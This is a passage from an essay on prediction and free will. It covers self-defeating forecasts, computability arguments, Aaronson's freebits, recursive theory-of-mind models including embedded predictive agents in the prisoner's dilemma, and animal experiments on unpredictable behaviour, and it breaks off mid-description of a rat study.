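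In 1954, Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. The main condition is that a small change in the published share never causes a sudden jump in the actual share. The actual share cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. So as the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, it must equal the actual share at some point.

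Scriven objected that elections may break this condition, because a forecast above 50% is also a prediction that the candidate will win, and voters may react to that. Suppose a candidate gets 45% of the vote if the pollster predicts she will win, and 55% otherwise. Then no published forecast can be correct. Scriven also pointed out that the pollster succeeds partly because he knows how voters respond to polls and the voters don't. A rich voter who paid for her own research could work out the forecast's effects and make an exact prediction wrong. Even so, the 1954 result shows that people can't always falsify a forecast about themselves once they hear it.

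### What this implies about determinism

The lamp can follow its rule in a deterministic world. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), the philosopher Jenann Ismael asks what would happen if Laplace's all-knowing intelligence had to tell such a device what the device was going to do.

The intelligence could not give a correct answer, however much it knew. If it says "off" whenever it can't find a correct answer, the lamp comes on. The intelligence can foresee this, but if it said "on" instead, the lamp would stay off. The past and the laws of nature already determine both what the intelligence will say and what the lamp will do, but nothing guarantees that they match.

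An observer outside the universe, whose forecasts had no effect on it, would not have this problem. Determinism therefore implies predictability only for such an observer. Ismael (2024), in *Laplace Meets Gödel*, argues that no being inside the world could predict everything, whether the world obeys classical mechanics or any other theory.

A predictor inside the world can often avoid this problem by keeping its forecast secret. The intelligence could seal its forecast of the lamp in an envelope, type nothing, and be right. Researchers who forecast a choice from a brain scan can likewise wait to tell the person until afterwards. So the lamp argument shows only that certain forecasts go wrong when certain agents learn them, not that human choices are unpredictable.

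Ted Chiang's short story *What's Expected of Us* (2005) imagines a device that seems to overcome even this limit. The device, called a Predictor, has a button and a green light, and the light always flashes one second before somebody presses the button. People try to beat it by waiting for the flash and then not pressing, but when they try this, the light never flashes. Many of them conclude that they have no free will, and some lose the will to do anything.

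A simple robot could watch the Predictor's light for one second and press the button if and only if it sees no flash. If the light flashes, the robot doesn't press, so the flash was a mistake. If the light doesn't flash, the robot presses, so there should have been a flash. The Predictor and the robot therefore cannot both work as described. Determinism does not imply the kind of forecast that Chiang's characters are reacting to, one they can see in time to defy but somehow never defy.

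These proofs don't remove the incompatibilists' main worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism alarms us because it means the distant past and the laws of nature fix our every move, whether or not anyone could predict it.

### The halting problem and decisions without shortcuts

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, adapt his proof to choices.

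Suppose a program A could always predict whether an agent will answer 0 or 1 to a given input. We could then write a program R that takes an agent's description as input, runs A to predict what that agent would answer if given its own description, and outputs the opposite. When R is given its own description, it runs A to predict its own answer and then outputs the opposite, so A is wrong. A can avoid this mistake only by never producing a prediction. So no program can correctly predict every agent.

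Nayakar and Srikanth also suggest that free will is a new kind of causation, beyond determinism and chance, that computers cannot simulate. This doesn't follow from their proof, because R is an ordinary program. The proof rules out a single method that predicts every agent, but it allows a different successful method for each one. And if an agent has to answer within a minute, a predictor can predict its answer by running a copy of it for a minute.

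Their own model also separates free will from unpredictability. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 1 for how far her understanding, rather than her impulses, controls her choices. A saint who scores 1 always does good, so she is completely predictable, yet she has the most free will possible. A criminal with a conscience who scores 0.5 does good or evil at random, which makes him much harder to predict, but in their view he has less free will.

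The physicist Seth Lloyd (2012) used the halting problem to explain why people feel free. He argued that a decision-maker that reasons like a computer cannot generally know what it will decide, or even whether it will reach a decision, until it has done the reasoning. For decisions with a time limit, he used a related theorem to argue that no general method of predicting them can always be quicker than making them. Lloyd suggested that a system is likely to believe it has free will if it decides by reasoning, can partly model itself and other decision-makers, and can't predict its own decisions. This is close to the social-predictive account, except that Lloyd is explaining the belief in free will. Like Turing's proof, his argument concerns general methods, so the brother can still know that his sister will order pistachio.

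Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following every orbit, but Wolfram thinks that many other processes, including some produced by very simple programs, have no such shortcut. If a woman's deliberation is irreducible, anyone who wants an exact forecast has to reproduce it, which would support Byrnes's point that determinism doesn't bypass her choice. But a faster computer could still finish before she does. Proving that a process has no shortcut is also very hard, and nobody has done it for human deliberation.

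### Aaronson: uncertainty without probabilities

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), asks whether physics might prevent even the best possible predictor from forecasting a person. He does not think ordinary randomness counts as freedom. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists know the exact probability that it will decay in the next hour, and he would call a person mechanical if scientists could predict her equally well.

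Aaronson is looking for what economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which no one can reliably assign probabilities. A casino knows the odds of a roulette wheel but may have no sensible way to estimate the odds that a new kind of entertainment will put it out of business. He thinks even the weather may be too predictable to qualify, since forecasters can give fairly accurate probabilities of rain.

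Aaronson's proposal relies on the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, according to which no machine can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's choices sometimes depended on such states in her brain, a scientist might be unable to learn enough about them to predict her without destroying her. Aaronson suggests that some of these states could have existed unmeasured since the beginning of the universe, so that no earlier fact would give a predictor the right probabilities. He calls such states freebits.

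Aaronson is sceptical of this picture himself, and claims only that it is sensible and that evidence could refute it. The picture would be false if outsiders could predict brains as well as they can predict a digital computer with a random-number generator. He calls this kind of unpredictability "freedom", distinguishes it from free will, and tends to think it is necessary but not sufficient for free will.

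The honest woman and her wallet are not a counterexample, because Aaronson asks whether someone could predict a person completely, and her friends can predict only some of what she does. It is harder to see why the lack of probabilities should matter. If a freebit tipped the woman towards coffee, she would have had no more control over the freebit than over a decaying atom. The proposal could show that nobody can build a perfect copy of her in advance, but it does not explain how the unpredictable part of her choice would be up to her.

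### A two-state source that is hard to predict

*The Ammann Hypothesis*, an online post that credits the idea to Nora Ammann, explains the feeling of free will without quantum physics. It begins with a fox chasing a hare and claims that the fox needs the larger brain, because producing complicated behaviour can be easier than predicting it. The post illustrates this with a source with only two hidden states.

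From A, the source either stays in A or moves to B, and prints 0 in both cases. From B, it either stays in B and prints 0, or returns to A and prints 1. Suppose each option has probability one half. An observer who sees only the printed digits wants to know the chance that the next digit will be 1.

After a 1, she knows that the source is in A, so the next digit must be 0. After that 0, it is equally likely to be in A or B. Let *b* be the probability that it is in B before she sees another digit. The chance of a 1 is *b*/2, so the chance of a 0 is 1 − *b*/2. The source also has a probability of one half of being in B afterwards and having printed 0, whichever state it started in. So if she does see a 0, the new probability that it is in B is

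(1/2) / (1 − *b*/2) = 1 / (2 − *b*)

Starting from *b* = 0, this gives the following values.

| Zeros since the last 1 | Probability of being in B | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| *n* | *n*/(*n* + 1) | *n*/(2(*n* + 1)) |

The chance of a 1 keeps rising towards one half but never reaches it. Each number of zeros requires a slightly different forecast, so a perfect predictor that has a separate state for each forecast needs infinitely many states, although the source has only two.

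In practice, the predictor needs little memory. As one reply to the post points out, it only has to count zeros, and a counter with 20 binary digits can count past a million. Long runs are also rare. The chance of seeing at least *n* zeros after a 1 is (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ, which is about 1.1% for ten zeros. A predictor that stopped counting at ten and kept using the forecast for ten would seldom be wrong, and never by more than five percentage points.

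Another reply has a better example, in which someone writes down the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Writing "11,413, 101, 113" takes one multiplication, but a reader who sees only 11,413 has to factor it to predict the rest. With primes hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time. The writer can easily predict the primes because he chose them.

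*The Ammann Hypothesis* suggests that a brain may face the same difficulty when it tries to predict its own actions. Because it can produce them more easily than it can predict them, it attributes them to a mysterious force, which it calls free will. Byrnes also traces the feeling of will to failed self-prediction. This could explain why a person's choices surprise her, but surprise alone isn't enough to make her feel that she chose, since a hiccup is also surprising and doesn't feel like a decision. The two-state source is easier to run than to predict, yet it has no self-model and doesn't compare options, so this property alone does not make a system free.

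### Simple machines that pass the test

The physicist Mark Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, makes the same objection with the example of a clockwork fairground figure. When someone inserts a coin, the figure pours a cup of tea and then either drinks it or leaves it. One hidden wheel reverses its choice every time, and another reverses it every seventh time. An observer would struggle to predict the choice even with these two wheels. With ten wheels that each have ten positions, the mechanism would have ten billion states, but an engineer who could see the wheels would still know exactly what the figure would do next. Hadley concludes that unpredictability is not a test of free will.

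Hadley proposes to test whether an agent does something unusual when challenged to show that it could. For example, a man who always signs with his right hand can pick up the pen with his left if someone asks whether he has to use the right. Hadley describes a deterministic agent that has independence as one of its goals and satisfies it by responding to such challenges. He claims a computer built this way would have free will.

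This agent is more interesting than the lamp because it weighs the challenge against its other reasons. But the test rewards the wrong behaviour. A boy who puts his hand near a flame whenever his friends dare him to would pass easily, while a girl who refuses because she thinks the dare is stupid would seem less free. Someone who always defies forecasts is also easy to control, since a waiter can get her to order tea by telling her that she will order coffee.

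In *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, the computer scientist Eric Sanchis (2018) defines free will as the ability to make a predictable choice and then immediately make another choice at random. One of his agents has to make a short journey. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey, and walks if the weather is nice. On a sunny day it first chooses to walk, but a switch may then make it pick at random between walking, cycling, driving and staying where it is.

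Sanchis rejects the two-stage model of free will, which Dennett and others have defended, partly because a chess program would satisfy it. But his own travelling agent would be far simpler than a chess program and would take only a few lines of code. He accepts that artificial agents can have free will in his sense. For anyone who wants free will to justify praise and blame, this is a good reason to reject his definition. An agent that works out the sensible thing to do and then abandons it at random seems to be malfunctioning.

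These machines show that the proofs alone cannot establish free will. Every announced forecast of the lamp turns out false, and most observers would fail to predict the clockwork figure, but neither machine is free in any sense that matters for praise and blame.

MacKay would probably have replied that he never simply equated freedom with unpredictability. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, an Edinburgh thesis, lists that idea among the important misunderstandings of his work. His argument is about what a person would be correct to believe. The lamp has no beliefs, so it can't be right or wrong to accept a forecast. The woman at breakfast can understand the scientist's forecast, ask whether it is true, and make up her mind.

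This reply is fair, but it means her freedom depends mainly on her ability to understand a forecast and respond to it for reasons. Some philosophers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control". If she learns that a company has predicted what she will buy in order to manipulate her, she may decide not to buy it. If a neighbour predicts that she will help him mend his shed, she may be happy to prove him right. She can do both in a deterministic world, and she is no less free when the forecast comes true.

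## Mathematical models of agents that predict each other and themselves

In Scriven's proof, one side predicts and the other tries to avoid being predicted, but more often each side does both. Ann's forecast of Ben then depends on his forecast of her, which depends on her forecast of him, and so on. Some mathematical models stop this regress after a few steps. Others are solved by finding a set of predictions that agree with one another.

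### Stopping at a fixed depth

Level-k models stop the regress at a fixed depth. A level-0 player chooses at random or out of habit, without reasoning about anyone. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

In a standard example, everyone in a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is about 50, so a level-1 player names 33. A level-2 player expects everybody else to name 33 and names 22, and a level-3 player names 15. The number approaches 0 as the level increases, reaching it only after infinitely many steps.

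Reasoning more deeply doesn't always help. Suppose Ann is the matcher in matching pennies, and a level-0 Ben always shows heads. At level 1, one step ahead of him, she shows heads and wins every round. At level 3, she expects him to have foreseen this and switched to tails, so she shows tails and loses every round. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) points out that a player whose opponents reason to a limited depth has to estimate that depth to respond well.

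Level-k players can't all be right about one another, because each player above level 0 assumes that the others reason less deeply than she does. When two level-2 players meet, for example, both are mistaken.

### What each extra order is worth

De Weerd and colleagues used simulations to measure how much an agent gains from each extra order of theory of mind in rock–paper–scissors and three other competitive games. Their zero-order agents predict an opponent's next move from its past moves. A first-order agent also considers what it would do in the opponent's place, and a second-order agent also considers that the opponent may be doing the same. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat less sophisticated opponents, but a third order added much less.

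In *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) found a similar pattern when agents traded with each other. First-order agents made better offers than agents without theory of mind. Second-order agents did better still, because they took into account the competing offers others might make. The returns diminished beyond the second order.

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* suggests one reason for this, using a simulated buyer and seller. A first-order buyer deceives the seller about what she likes. A second-order seller expects deception, so he distrusts most of what he sees and sets his prices cautiously. A third-order buyer understands his caution but can do little to deceive him, so she behaves much like the first-order buyer. The amount of calculation also grows steeply, because an agent that considers *m*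 possible types of opponent has to solve *m*ᵏ planning problems to reason at order *k*. With five types, it has to solve 5 problems at the first order, 25 at the second and 125 at the third.

In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) found that natural selection could limit how deeply agents think about each other, even if deeper thought required no extra resources. They simulated agents of different depths playing against each other and treated their winnings as evolutionary fitness. In competitive games, sophisticated agents could not fully exploit simpler ones, because they had more to learn about whom they were facing. Cooperative games favoured the simpler agents. This limit therefore depends on how much of an animal's social life is competitive, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every species.

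These results imply a limit to the arms race that Agüera y Arcas describes. An ape who models her companions at the second order might gain little from modelling them at higher orders, though she could still gain by modelling more of them or modelling them more accurately. This limit isn't a serious problem for the social-predictive account, which requires only second-order modelling.

### An agent that includes itself in the world it predicts

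In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) look for predictions that agree with one another instead of stopping the recursion at a fixed depth. The paper, which Agüera y Arcas co-wrote, gives the most mathematical version so far of the idea that predicting others leads to modelling oneself.

Meulemans and colleagues build on AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and plans accordingly. But it treats itself as outside the environment. Their embedded agent instead represents itself as part of the world it predicts. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour.

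Suppose Ann and Ben are AI agents who must choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that they run the same program and will therefore choose alike. Otherwise, their choices are independent. In both cases, she initially thinks each is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Her hypotheses then have these probabilities.

| Universe | If they run the same program | If they don't | Total |
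|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Ann cooperates, Ben defects | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Ann defects, Ben cooperates | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Both defect | 30% | 10% | 40% |

If Ann cooperates, she rules out the last two rows. Ben cooperates in 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so she should now think he cooperates with 80% probability. If she defects instead, the probability falls to 20%. Her action is evidence about Ben, even though it has no effect on him.

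An embedded agent uses a single model to predict both its observations and its own actions. The part that predicts its next action is its self-model, and the rest predicts what it will observe after a given action. After each action and observation, the agent raises the probability of the possible universes that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. It then chooses the available action that it predicts will lead to the most reward.

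This calculation requires the agent to give each of its possible actions a nonzero probability beforehand. If Ann were certain that she would defect, no universe on her list would contain her cooperating, and she could not work out what Ben would do if she cooperated.

The ideal agent in the paper doesn't consult its self-model when it chooses, because it can plan arbitrarily far ahead. A more practical version plans only one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. As the agent acts, its self-model learns to predict the choices of an agent that plans one step ahead, so planning one step and then relying on that prediction is equivalent to planning two steps. Under some further assumptions, repeating this process makes the agent as good as one that plans indefinitely far ahead. Here the self-model helps produce the choice, whereas the patients in the split-brain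 experiments used theirs only to explain choices afterwards.

### How the predictions can agree

An agent of this kind can count on learning the truth only if the true universe is among those it considers. This condition, which game theorists call a "grain of truth", is hard to meet when other agents are also making predictions. Suppose Ann's list of possibilities leaves out what Ben does. She can add it, but that changes her predictions and may change her behaviour. Her new behaviour may be missing from Ben's list, and if he adds it, his behaviour may change too. AIXI also fails the condition, because it considers only environments that a program could produce. No program can carry out all of AIXI's own reasoning, so AIXI doesn't consider a world containing a second AIXI.

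Fallenstein and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2015. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that can answer questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Is the chance that this program prints 1 greater than 50%?", even if the program consults the same oracle. A program could ask this question about itself and then do the opposite, like the lamp that defies forecasts. But the oracle can answer at random when the chance is exactly the one named in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so the chance is exactly 50% and the random answers are allowed.

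Meulemans and colleagues show that embedded agents with such an oracle can all be on one another's lists. They also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions directly about the agents' shared model of the world. With this oracle, all the agents must start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

They say that these agents have infinite-order theory of mind. The oracle's answers already account for everyone's reactions, because they are a fixed point, like the newspaper's forecast that half the town would go to the beach. So Ann doesn't need to think infinitely many thoughts about Ben.

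### What the proofs guarantee

If an agent's list of possible universes includes the true one, its predictions, including those about itself, become as accurate as one likes, given enough time. The agent doesn't need the world to stay the same, so it can learn to predict other agents that are still learning about it. In a repeated game where every agent sees all the moves, the agents come close to a state in which each does what is best according to its beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

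However, the agents' beliefs about paths they never take may be wrong. An agent that is convinced any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster will never change, so it will never find out that it was mistaken. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in more general environments, any set of deterministic policies can form such an equilibrium if the agents have the right beliefs, so the agents could all predict each other perfectly while behaving in ways that are bad for everyone.

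Nobody could build these agents, because they need an oracle that no computer could provide. They must also all use the same oracle, which is rather like agreeing in advance on how to predict each other. Meulemans and colleagues accept that any practical version would probably lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

They point out that large AI models resemble their agents in some ways. Such a model can predict both observations and actions in one sequence, and it can answer without simulating an endless regress. When its predictions are imperfect, explicitly reasoning through a few levels of the regress may help, though this adds only computation and no new information. But these models learn by adjusting to batches of past data, whereas the agents in the proofs update exact probabilities over a single unbroken history. The theorems therefore don't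 apply to these models, or to people.

### The prisoner's dilemma against someone similar

The choice that Ann and Ben face becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let *p* be the chance that Ben's choice matches Ann's, whichever she makes. If she treats her choice as evidence about his, she expects

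cooperating: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

defecting: 1*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*

She should cooperate if 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which is true when *p* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. In the table above, *p* was 80%, so she expects 2.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which raise the threshold to 3/4. In their main example, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round, so the prospect of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. Each starts by assigning some probability to the other being its copy. Because they always make the same choice, that probability rises every round.

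Suppose each agent initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is its copy. Suppose it also thinks an unrelated opponent would have had a 1 in 8 chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds and a 1 in 16 chance of defecting in all of the first four. After three rounds of mutual defection, each agent thinks there is a 47% chance that the other is its copy. After four rounds, this rises to 64%. With these payoffs, an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be its copy, so both defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards. If their initial estimate had been too low, they would have defected forever.

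A causal decision theorist would say that Ann should defect even against a perfect copy of herself. On this view, people should choose actions for their effects, and Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's. Let *q* be the chance that he cooperates, which is the same whatever she does. She expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, however likely he is to cooperate.

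The causal theorist can add that it is a mistake to choose an action just because it would be good news. Suppose a gene makes people fond of chess and gives them migraines. A woman who gave up chess might take this as a sign that she lacked the gene, but giving it up would not prevent migraines.

Defenders of evidential decision theory, which tells people to treat their choices as evidence, reply that two copies who follow it get 3 each, while two who follow causal decision theory get 1 each. Causal theorists answer that the first pair were lucky to have opponents who cooperated, and that either would have got 5 by defecting while the other cooperated. But if the copies are perfect, neither could have defected alone. The two theories disagree about whether Ann should take this into account or hold Ben's choice fixed, as she would with a stranger.

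Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal decision theory suits an agent that intervenes in a world from outside. They think an embedded agent, whose deliberation is part of the world, should use whatever its own choice reveals about the rest of the world. This is a good reason for Ann to include her choice in her predictions, but it doesn't refute causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist can agree that Ann is part of the physical world and still deny that Ben's choice depends on hers.

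The paper also gives an example that weakens the link between cooperation and self-modelling. A conventional agent that doesn't include itself in the world can learn to cooperate in the same game if it suspects that its environment copies its actions. It is wrong about the cause, since its choice doesn't make the other player cooperate, but it behaves the same way as an embedded agent. The embedded agent has a better reason to expect the other player to act as it does. A universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give significant weight to the possibility that the other player is similar to it.

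### Whether someone can predict a choice she is still making

An embedded agent has to assign a probability to each action it might take. Some philosophers think an agent can't do this while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a theory of decision should not include probabilities for the agent's own options, and Isaac Levi put a similar view as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

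One argument concerns betting. We can often measure how confident someone is by what she would pay for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if Ann orders tea. If she hardly cares what she drinks, she can buy the ticket for £6, order tea and make £4, and she would also buy it for £9. We therefore can't infer from the price she would pay how likely she thought she was to order tea before somebody offered her the bet.

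Levi also worried that a rational person who knows she will choose the best option has nothing left to decide once she works out which one it is. She can then be certain that she won't take the others, and he thought that this certainty means they are no longer options for her.

Alan Hájek defended the opposite view in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), as James Joyce and others had before him. The betting argument may show only that bets measure confidence poorly when they give people a reason to change what they do. Ann could have an opinion about her order an hour before she reaches the café, and her friend could have one while Ann reads the menu, so it would be strange if Ann alone had to lose hers when she starts deciding.

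Predicting another agent can also commit an agent to a prediction about herself. For example, Ann thinks Ben has an 80% chance of cooperating if she does and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she also thinks his overall chance of cooperating is 50%, the rules of probability commit her to a 50% chance of cooperating herself. She can avoid this only by assigning no overall probability to Ben's cooperation, which seems too much to give up just to avoid assigning one to her own.

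Hájek's side seems stronger to me, and Ainslie's theory needs something like it, since his dieter forecasts whether she will eat the cake while she is still deciding. But Spohn and Levi are right that a forecast can't replace a decision. If Ann thinks she will probably defect, that alone is no reason to defect. The ideal embedded agent uses probabilities for its own actions to learn about the world, but it chooses by comparing what would follow each action.

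### What the framework implies about free will

Meulemans and colleagues discuss free will directly. They begin with the familiar worry that neither determinism nor randomness leaves room for it, and offer a compatibilist answer based on Christian List's distinction between what is physically possible and what is possible for an agent.

In their version, the true universe determines what is physically possible, while what is "agentially possible" depends on the agent's beliefs. The agent doesn't know which universe it is in, or even which policy it is following, so several actions are agentially possible although only one may be physically possible. When it chooses, it acts as if it were deciding which universe to live in.

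This differs from List's own view. For List, several actions can be open to a person because many different physical states are compatible with her psychological state, and this would be true however well she knew herself. In the paper's version, the options are open because the agent doesn't know what it will do. But the convergence proof shows that it will learn to predict itself. If it always follows a deterministic policy, the probability it gives to its other actions shrinks towards zero as it learns, so it seems to become less free by getting to know itself. The honest woman who is sure she would return a lost wallet would be less free than someone who had no idea what they would do.

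The paper's better answer, taken from Dennett, is that the agent is "not a passive domino in a causal chain" because it considers what would follow from each action and takes the one it values most. It can do this even when it is almost certain which action it will take. This answer doesn't depend on ignorance, but Drescher had already given much the same account of a machine with no model of itself. Embedding adds richer deliberation, in which the agent considers what its choice indicates about others like it, but it isn't clear that this makes the choice freer.

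### Modelling that makes agents predictable

According to Agüera y Arcas's book, a creature that models those who model it becomes harder to predict, but the agents in the paper he co-wrote often become easier to predict. Each agent learns to forecast both itself and the others. The two copies in the prisoner's dilemma do well because each can expect the other to make the same choice, and their cooperation would be at risk if either acted erratically.

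The models give a different result when the agents' interests conflict. Suppose two of these agents play matching pennies and neither treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If they meet the conditions of the proof, they approach the standard solution, in which each shows heads half the time. Each can then accurately predict the odds that the other will show heads, but not what the other will do next.

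Both pairs of agents model themselves and each other, so modelling alone can't explain why only one pair is predictable. The difference comes from what they stand to gain. A defender of Agüera y Arcas could reply that even the cooperating pair may be hard for an outsider to predict. Someone who had watched them defect four times and didn't know that each suspected the other of being its copy would have little reason to expect them to cooperate in the fifth round.

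## Experiments with animals and people who gain by being hard to predict

In matching pennies, a player can become hard to predict by choosing at random or by modelling the opponent, and both methods may produce similar strings of heads and tails. Experimenters can still sometimes tell them apart. Random choice wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so a player who keeps winning more than half must have found a pattern in the opponent's play. A player who chooses at random also ignores earlier wins and losses, and so will miss an easy pattern that could be used to win more rounds.

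### Escaping from predators

Some predators exploit predictable escapes. A fish that senses a sudden change of pressure on one side bends into a C shape and darts the other way. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (Brembs, 2010) describes how the tentacled snake startles the fish with a part of its body further back, so that the fish darts straight into the snake's mouth.

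In 2008, Paolo Domenici and colleagues startled cockroaches with puffs of wind and measured which way they ran. They recorded 431 escapes by five cockroaches and also tested 86 individuals. The cockroaches favoured several directions, at roughly 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees from the source of the wind. Antikythera's *Forking Paths*, part of Agüera y Arcas's book, describes the choice among them as random. A predator could learn the directions and still not know which one a cockroach would take next.

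According to *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, prey can have more than one good escape direction, given the time they need to turn and the point where the predator's attack ends. Animals may therefore flee in different directions because of small differences in their positions, and confusing predators would be a side effect. Both explanations could be true, since an animal with several equally good directions can vary its choice without lowering its chance of escape.

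Moore, Cooper and colleagues compared jerboas, small desert rodents that hop on two legs, with four-legged rodents from the same area (*Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference*, 2017). The jerboas' paths were less predictable, and they were also less anxious in the open, where predators can easily see them. This suggests that erratic movement protects them, though hopping might help in other ways. Jerboas and cockroaches can both escape like this without a model of the predator's mind.

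### Flies with nothing to respond to

An animal that varies its behaviour may just be responding to small changes around it. To rule this out, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to a hook that measured their attempts to turn. Thirteen flies flew on the spot for 30 minutes inside a plain white drum. Two other groups of 13 could steer the drum around them, which had a single stripe for one group and a uniform pattern for the other. The flies in the white drum had nothing to steer by, but they kept making sudden turns.

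Maye and colleagues then tested whether noise alone could explain when the flies turned. They found more long gaps between turns than there would be if the flies turned at random at a steady average rate. Shuffling the gaps also changed the structure of the sequence, which it should not have done if the rate had simply drifted at random. Finally, they used the early part of each recording to forecast the rest. Their forecasts improved when they used nonlinear models, in which a small cause can have a disproportionately large effect.

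The researchers concluded that the fly's brain produces much of the variation itself, through an unstable process that amplifies small differences. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown what the process is. They tried to imitate it with a simulated agent made of three linked generators. They could tune the agent to turn like a fly or to produce the nonlinear pattern, but they did not get it to do both at once.

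Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2023) analysed the same flights with a different method in *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*. They estimated the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each sequence, since a random sequence has no program much shorter than itself. They too rejected the idea that flies with nothing to look at just turn at random.

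The experiment therefore shows neither pure randomness nor modelling of an opponent. Maye and colleagues say their results refute "behavioral determinism", by which they mean the view that an animal's surroundings fix what it does, apart from some noise. But they accept that the process in the fly's brain may itself be deterministic. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* supports this possibility with a fully deterministic controller that makes robots vary their behaviour in ways an observer could not trace to a source.

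### Whether a variable fly has some free will

Björn Brembs, who took part in the fly experiment, argues that this kind of variability is the biological basis of free will. Predictable animals get eaten, but an animal that always acted erratically would be bad at feeding and mating, so brains have evolved to control how much behaviour varies. For example, a fly soon stops turning left if a beam of heat hits it whenever it tries. Brembs adopts the two-stage model of free will that Dennett and others have proposed. He thinks variability is necessary for free will but not sufficient, that free will comes in degrees, and that it doesn't require consciousness.

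Brembs goes further and claims that animals can act differently in identical circumstances. He cites experiments on nervous systems removed from leeches, in which the same electrical pulse sometimes produced the nerve signals for swimming and sometimes those for crawling. But the nerve cells could have been in a slightly different state each time, so the circumstances may not have been identical. Van Inwagen's argument holds the whole past fixed, which no experiment can do. Brembs believes that quantum events make the world indeterministic, but he admits that nobody knows how much they contribute to what animals do.

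His theory of the self is more useful for testing the social-predictive account. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt put hoverflies inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder rotated, the flies turned with it. When the cylinder was still and a fly turned, the stripes moved across its eyes in much the same way, but it didn't react. The researchers then twisted the flies' heads upside down and glued them in place, which reversed the motion the flies saw. Any fly that started walking now ran in circles. The flies had evidently been expecting their own turns to move the stripes in a particular direction, rather than ignoring the stripes.

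So a hoverfly has a simple self-model, in the sense that it predicts how its own movements will change what it sees. It doesn't need to model another animal to do this. This suggests that modelling others enriched a self-model that animals already had. It doesn't refute Agüera y Arcas, who is interested in a self that can imagine missing a flight.

### Rewarding animals for variety

Animals can also learn to vary their behavior when they have no opponent. In 1985 Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer rewarded pigeons for making eight pecks across two keys in an order that differed from each of their last 50 attempts. The pigeons produced highly varied sequences but became more repetitive when the food no longer depended on variety. Hills describes an experiment in which porpoises got a reward only for doing something they had never done before and learned to keep inventing new actions.

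In 2004 Daeyeol Lee, Dominic Barraclough and colleagues had monkeys play a game against a computer. The monkeys looked at one of two targets on a screen and got juice if the computer had picked the same one. At first the computer chose at random. The monkeys strongly preferred one target, which didn't reduce their chance of getting juice because either choice would win half the time.

When the computer began to exploit patterns in their past choices, the monkeys chose the two targets about equally often. But they still tended to repeat a choice that had won and abandon one that had lost. The computer couldn't detect this habit because it didn't analyze past rewards. When a third version of the computer did analyze them, the habit became much weaker and the monkeys' choices were close to random.

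The monkeys therefore became more random only as far as the opponent made it worthwhile. The researchers explained most of this with a simple learning rule, in which a monkey values a target more after winning with it and less after losing with it, and usually picks the target it values more. A monkey following this rule wouldn't need to know it had an opponent.

### Rats that stop trying to outguess a computer

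The most detailed evidence comes from rats. Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats choose between a left and a right port while a computer tried to predict each choice. A rat could get a reward only if the computer guessed wrong, so random choice would earn a reward on 50% of trials. The researchers used three predictors:

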